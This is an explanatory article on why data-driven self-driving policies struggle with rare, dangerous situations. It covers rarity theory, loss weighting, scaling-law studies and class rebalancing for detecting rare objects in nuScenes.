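# The long-tail problem for data-driven driving policies

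## What is a learned driving policy, and what is its long tail?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that turns what the car senses into a planned path, or directly into steering, braking and acceleration. For most of the history of self-driving cars, engineers wrote large parts of that software by hand, as rules. In a learned driving policy, a neural network plans or controls the driving, and it learns to do so mainly from recordings of people, and lately of driverless cars, on real roads. Most of those recordings are uneventful. Much of the danger on the road comes from situations that are each very rare, such as a car on fire in the lane ahead, and engineers call these situations together the long tail. The long-tail problem is that ordinary driving data contain few or no examples of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

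### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localization module works out where the car is on a map. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to pick a safe and comfortable path, and control turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

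When a cyclist approaches a parked van, the perception module outputs a box labeled "cyclist" and the cyclist's speed, the prediction module outputs a path that swings out around the van, and the planning module slows the car to leave room. Any of these modules may contain a neural network. The system is modular because engineers build or train each module separately for its own job. When the car brakes unnecessarily, they can look for the module that went wrong.

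The drawback of a modular design is that little information passes between modules. If the perception module passes on only labeled boxes, the planner never receives information that does not fit in a box. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that a perception module may score better on its own tests in ways that hardly matter for planning.

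An end-to-end system trains all its stages together for the final driving task, so an error in the path leads to corrections at every earlier stage. In the strictest form, a single network converts camera images directly into steering commands. But Guan and colleagues point out that the term has become loose. Many systems called end-to-end still produce maps, object lists or grids of occupied space along the way, and training tunes these to improve the final plan.

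In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that it trains its network end to end, but that the network also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, and that a separate validation layer checks the paths the network proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument.

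Tesla has gone further toward a single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that runs from camera input to the car's controls. The British company Wayve also trains one large model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Mobileye in Israel and Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai also develop automated driving systems with learned components.

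In the United States, Waymo has by far the most driverless experience. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and its fleet stood at roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data discussed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

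Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller than Waymo's. By early November it carried passengers in seven cities without a safety monitor in the car, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Fort Worth launch. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles; Waymo had more than 200 million. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether Tesla's figure included supervised driving.

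### What it means to train on fleet data

Fleet data are sensor recordings and driving logs gathered from many cars in ordinary use. A single training example might pair a few seconds of camera images with the path the human driver took next. The policy receives the images and outputs a path of its own. A formula called the loss gives a higher number the further this path lies from the recorded one. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters to lower it. The training program makes a small change in that direction, then repeats the process many times with new batches of examples.

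When the recorded actions are those of human drivers, this is called behavior cloning. Guan and colleagues find that imitation of human or expert driving is still the dominant source of training signal. Developers often add a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and earns rewards for good outcomes such as wider safety margins. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that imitation produces a broadly competent policy that can struggle with rare cases, because the relevant examples are sparse or missing. They are optimistic about what reinforcement learning can do in these cases.

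The training distribution is the relative frequency with which different situations appear in the training data, and it can differ a good deal from their frequency on the road. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) reports a manual inspection of nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings that many researchers use for training and testing. The training part contained no three-point turns. Moving off again after a full stop, which most drivers do several times on any city trip, appeared in 14 training scenes, and the moments of acceleration in those scenes made up 0.28% of the training samples. These frequencies matter because standard training lowers the expected loss, an average over the training distribution, so a situation counts roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

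Developers can also keep some situations away from the policy. An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system has approval to operate. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo began in Austin with a bounded service area and widened it as it confirmed from its data that the system could handle local traffic. Such limits work well for avoiding snow or unpaved mountain roads, but they do little about a mattress falling off a truck, which can happen on any street inside the boundary.

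### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two basic ways to test a policy without putting it on the road. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recording of a human's drive and outputs a plan at each moment, and the tester measures how far each plan is from what the human driver did. The recording is fixed, so the policy's outputs don't change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the viewer. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the policy's actions do change what happens next. If it brakes, the gap ahead widens, and in a good simulator the car behind brakes too.

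Suppose a policy drifts slightly to the right. In an open-loop test, each plan ends a few centimeters off, but the car is then reset to where the human driver had it, so the policy still scores well. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up until the car scrapes along parked vehicles. An open-loop test can also score a policy too low, because it penalizes the policy for passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right. Guan and colleagues also describe a shortcut in which a policy can score well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own current motion while making little use of the camera images.

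Closed-loop tests also have problems, mainly that simulated traffic may not behave like real traffic. Some benchmarks therefore combine the two methods. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the tested car simulated sensor images that change as it moves, while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. The traffic is realistic, but the other vehicles don't react to the tested car.

### Four kinds of rarity

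The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for much of the danger. An edge case is a long-tail situation that the software was not built or trained to handle well. (The literature also uses "corner case", often as a synonym. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, records attempts to distinguish the two terms, but usage has not settled.) Long-tail situations are rare for quite different reasons.

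Some long-tail situations involve a rare object. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a planner that checks only for free space would drive past the flames, when the better choice is to take another route or make a U-turn.

In other situations, all the objects are familiar but one of them does something rare. Waymo's example is a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The car is easy to recognize, but its path is hard to predict because the policy has to assign some probability to a movement that almost no car in the data has made.

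Rare conditions affect the whole scene at once. In fog or heavy rain, cameras lose much of what they normally pick up, and every other task becomes harder. Researchers disagree on whether these conditions belong in the long tail. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) classes night, fog and heavy rain as common but hard driving and keeps "long-tail" for odder events. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset, counts both adverse weather and night-time as long-tail. Night driving is common in general, but the paper includes it because it is rare in the dataset, where 88% of scenarios took place by day.

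The last kind is a rare combination of common things. A police officer, a damaged car and a green traffic light are all ordinary, but when an officer at the scene of a collision waves traffic through by hand against the signal, the meaning of the light changes. This kind is probably the hardest to list in advance, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things being combined.

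Rarity alone does not make a situation matter, however. A camel in a roadside field is rare, but the right response is to keep driving. *nuReasoning* (2026), another long-tail dataset, accounts for this when selecting clips. An automated evaluator scores each clip from 1 to 10, and an unusual object earns a high score only if the car has to respond to it, for example by braking. This rule is sensible for finding dangerous situations, but it can miss those in which the recorded driver should have reacted and did not.

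### The curse of rarity

"Long tail" is a loose phrase, and two engineers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University have tried to replace it with something exact. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a commentary published in 2024, argue that the shape of the probability distribution is beside the point. Whether or not the curve has a long tail in the statistician's sense, safety-critical events are rare, and they occur in scenes with a vast number of variables. The two difficulties compound. (The shape does seem to matter for one practical question. If most of the danger sat in twenty rare kinds of event, engineers could work through the list, and with a true long tail they never reach the end.)

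Traffic deaths are rare per mile driven. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that 16,750 people were killed in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). That is one death per 98 million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 12,000 miles a year about 8,000 years to cover. The estimated rate for all of 2025 was slightly higher, at 1.10 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*).

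Rare events are hard to learn from because training estimates the gradient from batches of examples. If a critical event occurs once in a million examples and each batch holds 1,000, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no instance of it. The ordinary examples in those batches still change the parameters. Even if their effects cancel out over the long run, they do not cancel within any one batch, and the remaining noise obscures the signal from the rare event.

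Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem. Let *p* be the probability of a critical event. They compare the usual gradient estimate, which uses all the data, with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical example to zero. Given two assumptions, both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the usual one is at least 1/*p* times as large. For a one-in-a-million event, it is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity because they define rarity as the number of zeros in 1/*p*. Each additional zero multiplies the minimum ratio between the variances by ten.

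The factor of a million rests on two assumptions. The first is that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The second is that the size of an example's push is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng say that the second fits best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. But that is also when a policy learning to drive by imitation learns the most from ordinary data, since it cannot yet hold a lane. Once the policy has mastered ordinary driving, the first assumption becomes more plausible and the second less so, because the rare examples now produce the largest errors. The factor of a million is therefore best read as an idealized case. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly, and their main example is a different task, training simulated traffic to challenge a car under test, where the uneventful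 moments do carry almost no information.

The number of variables makes rare events harder to handle. Ten features of a scene with ten possible settings each give ten billion combinations, and a city street has far more than ten features. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint of the same title explains that rarity and the number of variables each undermine the standard remedy for the other. Statisticians handle rare events with tools such as importance sampling, which deliberately draws rare cases more often and then corrects for it, but these tools can break down when there are many variables. Deep learning copes well with many variables, but it needs plenty of examples of whatever it is to learn, and rare events provide few.

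Training only on critical examples is one possible solution, but it requires deciding which examples are critical. The preprint argues that the set should include near misses as well as crashes, because a policy needs to learn from escapes as well as failures, and that the calm seconds before a crash may not belong in it. A better policy also produces fewer critical events, so each improvement leaves less data for the next one.

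Humans are an exception to this. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, hardly any of which can include a serious emergency. But before they start, new drivers have spent many years learning about fire, police officers and what a child running after a ball will do next. Liu and Feng see large language and vision models as a possible source of such knowledge for cars, but warn that these models still hallucinate.

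## Why does training on average error neglect rare, dangerous situations?

The expected loss, which standard training lowers, is a sum with one term for each kind of situation. Suppose that driving divides into numbered situations. Let *p*₁ be the share of training examples that show situation 1, and let *ℓ*₁ be the policy's average loss on those examples. Then:

expected loss = *p*₁*ℓ*₁ + *p*₂*ℓ*₂ + *p*₃*ℓ*₃ + …

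A situation that occurs with probability *p* contributes *p* times its own loss to the average error. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay for Mobileye, gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. A policy could get this scene wrong every time, and the failure would still add only an amount proportional to *p* to the average that training reduces. The policy's average time between failures might also look acceptable.

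### Where the discount comes from

Multiplying by *p* is reasonable in itself. Expected utility theory, the best-known formal account of rational choice under uncertainty, also weights each outcome by its probability. If *h*₁ is the average harm that a policy's errors cause in situation 1, the policy's expected harm is *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ and so on. A one-in-a-million event should get a one-in-a-million weight, as long as that weight is applied to a number that reflects how bad the event is.

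In behavior cloning, the training loss measures only distance from the recorded path, so driving half a meter too far to the right adds the same loss whether the space there is empty or holds a cyclist. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the imitation loss also has no explicit term for traffic rules, and that the model has to learn them from examples.

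Distance also has a much narrower range than harm. Over the few seconds that a plan covers, an ordinary path might end a meter from the recorded one and a terrible path tens of meters away. Harm ranges from a slightly uncomfortable ride to several deaths. Other common loss formulas also compress this range. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, describes a model that predicts movement as a series of small discrete steps. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the step the road user actually took. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a million gives a loss of 13.8, only about twenty times as much.

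Training on average error implicitly discounts rare outcomes, giving them less weight than their probability times their harm as a side effect. In a made-up example, ordinary driving errors have a harm of 1 and a loss of 1 per clip, and one clip in a million contains an event with a million times the harm but only ten times the loss. That event contributes as much expected harm as all the ordinary errors, but only about 0.001% of the average loss.

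| | Ordinary driving | Rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 1 | 0.000001 |
| Harm per clip | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability × harm | about 1 | 1 |
| Loss per clip | 1 | 10 |
| Probability × loss | about 1 | 0.00001 |

The event accounts for about half of all expected harm but about 1/100,000 of the training signal. Engineers would have to multiply its loss by 100,000 to make its share of the training signal match its share of the harm.

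They can do that only if the event is in the data. If an event occurs in one clip in a million, the chance that a random sample of a million clips contains no instance of it is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The training loss then has no term for the event, so there is nothing to multiply. A larger fleet can collect more clips, and with three million the chance of missing the event falls to 5%. Waymo says that its cars now deal with one-in-a-million events every week. But more data of the same kind does not change the mismatch between loss and harm.

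The weights matter because real networks have limited capacity and real training stops at some point. A network that could fit every situation perfectly would minimize the sum of errors by minimizing each one, whatever its weight. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a toy case that isolates the effect of training time. Each class of example has its own parameter, so fitting one class doesn't interfere with fitting another. Each step of gradient descent still multiplies the parameter's distance from its best value by 1 − *απ*, where *α* is the step size and *π* is the class's share of the data. With a step size of 1, that distance halves at every step for a class that makes up half the data, but takes about 700,000 steps to halve for a one-in-a-million class.

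### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Unlike that toy case, driving data contain randomness, because several actions are often acceptable and a recording shows only one of them. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that this ambiguity in ordinary driving masks what a network could learn from rare events.

In an artificial problem, a small network with one hidden layer sorts inputs into two classes. One common type of example makes up 90% of the data, and its label is random, with both classes equally likely. It represents a scene where a driver could equally well merge or wait. Many rare examples make up the other 10%, and each has one fixed, correct label. Training uses plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little after each randomly drawn example.

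A rare example with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. Its label never changes, so each appearance pushes the relevant parameter in the same direction, and the pushes add up to a signal proportional to *pT*.

The common example appears at most of the other steps. Even if the network has already learned that this example's two labels are equally likely, each appearance still updates the weights, because the network predicts half and half and the data show one label or the other. These updates go in opposite directions at random and partly cancel, so their sum grows like a random walk, in proportion to √*T*. Only part of each update affects the rare example. If the inputs have *d* dimensions, the share along any one direction is about 1/√*d*, so the accumulated noise is about √(*T*/*d*).

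Dividing signal by noise gives:

*pT* ÷ √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

The network learns the rare example reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires *T* to be at least about 1/(*dp*²). With *p* at one in a million and *d* at 1,000, that is a billion steps. The event first appears after about a million steps, so the network has to see it roughly a thousand times to learn it reliably. An event ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps. Liu and Feng's theorem about gradient variance also leads to a 1/*p*² dependence, because learning from the rare examples alone takes data in proportion to 1/*p*, and the extra variance multiplies this by another 1/*p*.

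In the last part of the derivation, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the analysis from one rare event to the whole tail. They assume a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common rare example has probability proportional to *i*^(−*β*). Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. The exponent *β* must be above 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more probability lies far out in the tail.

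1. Suppose the network has learned every example more common than rank *i*. Its remaining error, *ε*, is the total probability of everything from rank *i* onward, which is proportional to *i*^(−(*β*−1)).
2. Solving this for *i* and putting the answer into the Zipf formula gives the probability of the example that the network has to learn next: *p* is proportional to *ε*^(*β*/(*β*−1)).
3. Putting that *p* into 1/(*dp*²) gives the number of steps: *T* is proportional to 1/(*d* × *ε*^(2*β*/(*β*−1))).
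4. With *d* fixed, solving for the error gives *ε* proportional to *T*^(−(*β*−1)/(2*β*)).

For *β* = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For *β* = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would then take 10²⁰ times as much, which is more than any fleet could collect.

### How much of this carries over to real cars

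The figure of 10²⁰ depends on *β*, whose value of 1.25 is illustrative rather than measured from driving data. It also matters how much of the slow progress comes from noise rather than from rarity alone.

An older, simpler model helps to separate the effect of rarity from that of noise. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied a learner that memorizes every example it sees and makes mistakes only on new ones. After *n* examples, it has probably seen everything with a probability above 1/*n*. For Zipf data, its error falls with an exponent of (*β*−1)/*β* in Mobileye's notation. At *β* = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so with rarity alone, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. The noise in Mobileye's construction halves the exponent, which raises that factor to 1,024.

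Hutter also found that random labels don't change the Zipf exponent for this type of learner, because it stores each kind of example separately and confusion about one kind cannot affect another. The information about a rare example is in the data from its first appearance, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's phrase "fundamental information-theoretic limits" seems too strong. The extra delay in learning it comes from a training method that lets common examples disturb the parameters that the rare one depends on.

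Several other features of the construction probably make it harsher than real driving. Its rare examples can have arbitrary labels, so learning one doesn't help with the next, whereas a policy that learns to brake for a fallen ladder has learned something useful about a fallen motorcyclist. If *d* is a million instead of 1,000, the formula requires only a million steps for the one-in-a-million event, and the penalty for noise disappears. In the ideal network described in the essay's appendix, the hidden units for rare examples switch off on common examples and are not updated, so the noise should fade as the units specialize. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without proof, that deep networks would do worse than their small one because noise compounds from layer to layer.

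The training method is also out of date. Most large models now train with Adam or a variant of it, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move. Kunstner and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent on handwritten digits. They kept the ten usual classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The gap appeared even when each step used the entire data set, so random sampling did not cause it. This weakens the case for applying Mobileye's exponent to current driving models, and Baniodeh and colleagues did use a variant of Adam. But it does not remove the problem. Adam rescales the signal and the noise in a parameter together, so it may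 help less with coin-toss labels than with small gradients.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument. The essay ends by pointing readers to Meteor, the company's tool for finding rare failures, and the companion essay promotes a training objective called scenario boosting. The basic point still holds despite the criticism. Uneventful driving can slow down learning about rare events, beyond the delay from waiting for them to appear, though the size of that slowdown is much less certain.

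### Scaling laws measured on driving data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If learning from driving data were as slow as Mobileye's example suggests, we might expect these experiments to show it.

Baniodeh and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As computing power increased, the loss fell toward a constant, following a power law. The constant may reflect real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the experiment, such as overlapping clips and a simplified description of each scene. For a given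 amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The researchers suspect this is partly because driving data consist mostly of dull maneuvers like going straight, so a model needs a lot of data to capture the less common ones.

They also tested the models in a closed-loop simulator, where the number of failed scenarios fell as computing power grew. This is the best evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a policy that stopped for a hazard the human had driven past would fail. The paper warns that its range of computing power, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish a scaling law for the driving measures. Waymo's *New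 Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's public summary, makes a stronger claim, that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance.

Two other studies found a gap between how well a model predicts and how well it drives. Zheng and colleagues, at the carmaker Li Auto and Chinese research institutes, trained driving models on up to 4 million demonstrations. The average distance between planned and recorded paths was proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188. They found no such power law in simulation, where scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly after somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

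In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving data. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and true positions three seconds ahead. With more data, the error fell toward a floor, and the part above the floor shrank as a power law with an exponent of about 0.4. By their fitted curve, the floor made up about 93% of the error left at 8,192 hours, which is why they estimated that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. The floor depended partly on network size, since a larger network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours. In a simulated highway lane-keeping test, the average distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometer.

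These results don't fully contradict Waymo's, because the models, simulators and definitions of failure all differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and vehicles, concludes that loss on unseen data is a weak predictor of closed-loop success. Perception may follow a different pattern. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of models that locate objects in three dimensions, did not find the strong scaling laws seen in language models. It attributes this to imperfect automatic labels and to driving data being similar even across separate stretches of road.

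The exponents are easier to compare as the amount of extra data needed to halve the error.

| Source | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, theory with *β* = 1.25 | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Hutter, theory with *β* = 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, measured path error | 0.188 | about 40 times |
| Naumann and colleagues, lane changes, error above the floor | 0.348 | about 7 times |
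| Naumann and colleagues, lane keeping, error above the floor | 0.413 | about 5 times |

The measured exponents are all above 0.1, but they describe average error on mostly ordinary data, and 91.8% of NVIDIA's data was lane keeping. Error fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping, as the theory would suggest, but lane changes are also harder to predict. At 3% of the data, they are also 30,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million event. A proper test would group situations by their rarity in the training data and measure how quickly error falls for each group.

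Zheng and colleagues took two uncommon types of lane change and merge that their model handled badly, and doubled the number of examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million. Path error in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. By their overall law, doubling the entire data set would cut average error by about 12%. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations therefore reduced error in these situations about as much as adding two million random ones would reduce average error. The test was open-loop and covered only two situations, but it supports the idea that the mix of data matters more than the volume for rare situations.

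### Ignoring small risks on purpose

People also ignore small risks deliberately, and some philosophers defend the practice. A risk small enough to ignore legitimately is called *de minimis*. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith describes noticing a missing ingredient while cooking and deciding whether to drive to the shops. The cook does not consider the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way.

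Smith sets out a rule for such cases, based on proposals by several other writers, before developing a different one. An agent following the rule sets a threshold *t* slightly above zero. For each possible action, the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below *t* and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. (Some automated planners use a related threshold, the chance constraint.) The rule is meant for cases such as a stranger threatening to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real and several billion people would die, ordinary expected utility theory implies that you should hand it over. If *t* is above one in a billion, you can ignore that chance and keep the wallet under the rule.

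Implicit discounting resembles this rule in that making the harm larger changes nothing. In the example of the million clips, the rare event could do a billion times the harm of an ordinary error instead of a million times, and its share of the training loss would stay at 1/100,000. The size of the data set also sets an approximate probability threshold, because most events with a probability far below one in *n* are missing from a sample of *n* clips and so have a weight of exactly zero. Both approaches also fail when small risks add up. A driver who ignores ten thousand different events, each with a probability of one in a million, ignores a combined probability of about 1%.

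Somebody has to choose *t*, and other people can then argue about it, but nobody chooses the implicit discount. The discount depends on the data, the loss, the training method and how much the rare event resembles more common ones, and an engineer can't look it up. It is also usually partial, since a policy that has learned from similar events may handle one it has never seen.

More importantly, Smith's rule uses the probability of an outcome given the action and the evidence available at the time, whereas average training error weights each situation by how often it appears in the data. Before a trip, the chance of meeting a fallen motorcyclist may be low enough to ignore. Once the rider is lying in the lane ahead, the chance of hitting them by driving on is close to 1, far above any sensible threshold, so a driver following the rule brakes. A learned policy's response to the same scene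 still depends on training that gave the scene almost no weight because it was rare.

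## Why are unusual objects missed, and does reweighting the loss help?

The effects of an uneven training distribution are easiest to measure in perception, because annotators label each object by class and researchers can count the labels. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects from 23 classes in two frames from each second of driving.

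The most common class has about 10,000 times as many boxes as the least common. A data card for the dataset, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 493,322 boxes for cars, 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 49 for ambulances. There are even fewer distinct objects than boxes. An ambulance that stays in view for a whole scene produces about 40 boxes, so the 49 could come from as few as two vehicles. The team also chose some scenes for their rare classes, so the imbalance in ordinary driving is probably larger.

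The official benchmark leaves most of these classes out. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with too few boxes, which left ten, so strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances don't affect the score. Children count as pedestrians, but about 95% of the boxes in that merged class are adults, and a detector that missed every child in the dataset could still find 99% of the pedestrians.

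### Three ways to give rare classes more weight

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017. It reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The ordinary loss is −ln *p*, and the focal loss is:

−(1 − *p*)^*γ* × ln *p*

A common choice for *γ* is 2. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for a car, the ordinary loss is 0.105, and the factor of 0.1² cuts it to 0.00105. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct label for an ambulance, the ordinary loss is 2.30, and the factor of 0.9² cuts it to 1.87. With 10,000 such cars and one such ambulance, the ambulance accounts for 0.2% of the ordinary loss and 15% of the focal loss. The formula doesn't use class counts, so it also gives more weight to common objects that are hard to recognize, such as a half-hidden car.

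Class-balanced loss, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, does use the counts. The simplest approach would be to divide each example's loss by the number of examples in its class, but then one ambulance box would count as much as 10,000 car boxes. Cui and colleagues start from the idea that examples overlap, so the ten-thousandth car adds much less information than the first. They replace the count *n* with an effective number of samples:

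*E* = (1 − *β*^*n*) / (1 − *β*)

Each example's loss is then multiplied by 1/*E*, where *E* is the effective number of examples in its class. *E* is a sum in which the first example counts as 1, the next as *β*, the one after that as *β*², and so on. With *β* at 0.9999, *E* can't exceed 10,000. For the nuScenes counts, this gives much milder weights than dividing by the number of examples in the class.

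| Class | Boxes | Effective number | Weight by simple division (car = 1) | Class-balanced weight (car = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 10,000 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Child | 2,066 | 1,867 | 239 | 5.4 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 1,017 | 460 | 9.8 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 491 | 981 | 20 |
| Ambulance | 49 | 49 | 10,068 | 205 |

These weights reflect rarity, not harm. The dataset has 2,713 boxes for bicycle racks, so a bicycle rack would get a weight of 4.2, not far below the 5.4 for a child. Engineers could add a factor for harm, but they would have to choose it themselves.

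Class-balanced resampling changes how often training uses an example and leaves the loss alone. The best-known version for nuScenes is class-balanced grouping and sampling (CBGS), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose there are *K* classes, and make a list for each class of the frames that contain it. If one class's list makes up a share *f* of all the entries, the method samples from that list at a rate of:

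*r* = (1/*K*) / *f*

With ten classes, a class that supplies 0.5% of the entries gets a rate of 20, so each of its frames appears about 20 times. A class that supplies 25% gets a rate of 0.4.

Repeating a whole frame to show a rare object more often also repeats the common objects in it. The average nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so twenty copies of a frame with one stroller would also contain about 400 vehicles. To avoid this, CBGS also copies the lidar points of rare objects from one scene and pastes them into others.

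The CBGS entry won the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge, and Caesar and colleagues note that the top entries all sampled rare classes more often. The entries also used different networks, so the results don't isolate the effect of sampling. Ma, Peri and colleagues conclude in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023) that CBGS works well for classes with a moderate number of examples, such as bicycles, but doesn't significantly improve results for strollers or debris.

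### Accuracy on common and rare objects

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including the rare ones. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and raises fewer false alarms. They averaged the scores separately for common classes (more than 50,000 boxes each), medium classes (5,000 to 50,000) and rare classes (fewer than 5,000).

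CenterPoint, a leading lidar detector at the time, scored 76.4 on common classes and 3.5 on rare ones. The off-the-shelf version scored only 0.1 on both strollers and children, even though it was already trained with focal loss.

Peri and colleagues raised the stroller score from 0.1 to 31.6 in three steps. They first replaced CenterPoint's separate output networks for different groups of classes with a single shared one, which raised the score to 4.3. They then raised it to 8.7 by training the detector to predict broader labels as well. A stroller also counted as a "pedestrian" and an "object", so stroller detection could benefit from what the network had learned about related classes. The rest of the gain came from running a camera-based detector alongside the lidar one and discarding every lidar detection that had no camera detection nearby.

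The camera filter works because the two sensors make different mistakes. Lidar measures positions precisely, but a stroller reflects so few laser pulses that even people struggle to recognize one from the points alone. A camera shows what the object is but gives a poor estimate of its distance. On rare classes, the camera detector alone scored 2.9 and the improved lidar detector alone scored 4.3, while the two combined scored 9.4.

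Children remained hard to detect, with a score of only 5.3. The score rose to 15.2 when mix-ups between related classes, such as labeling an adult "child", no longer counted as false alarms. Confusing an adult with a child matters much less than failing to detect the child if the car brakes for both.

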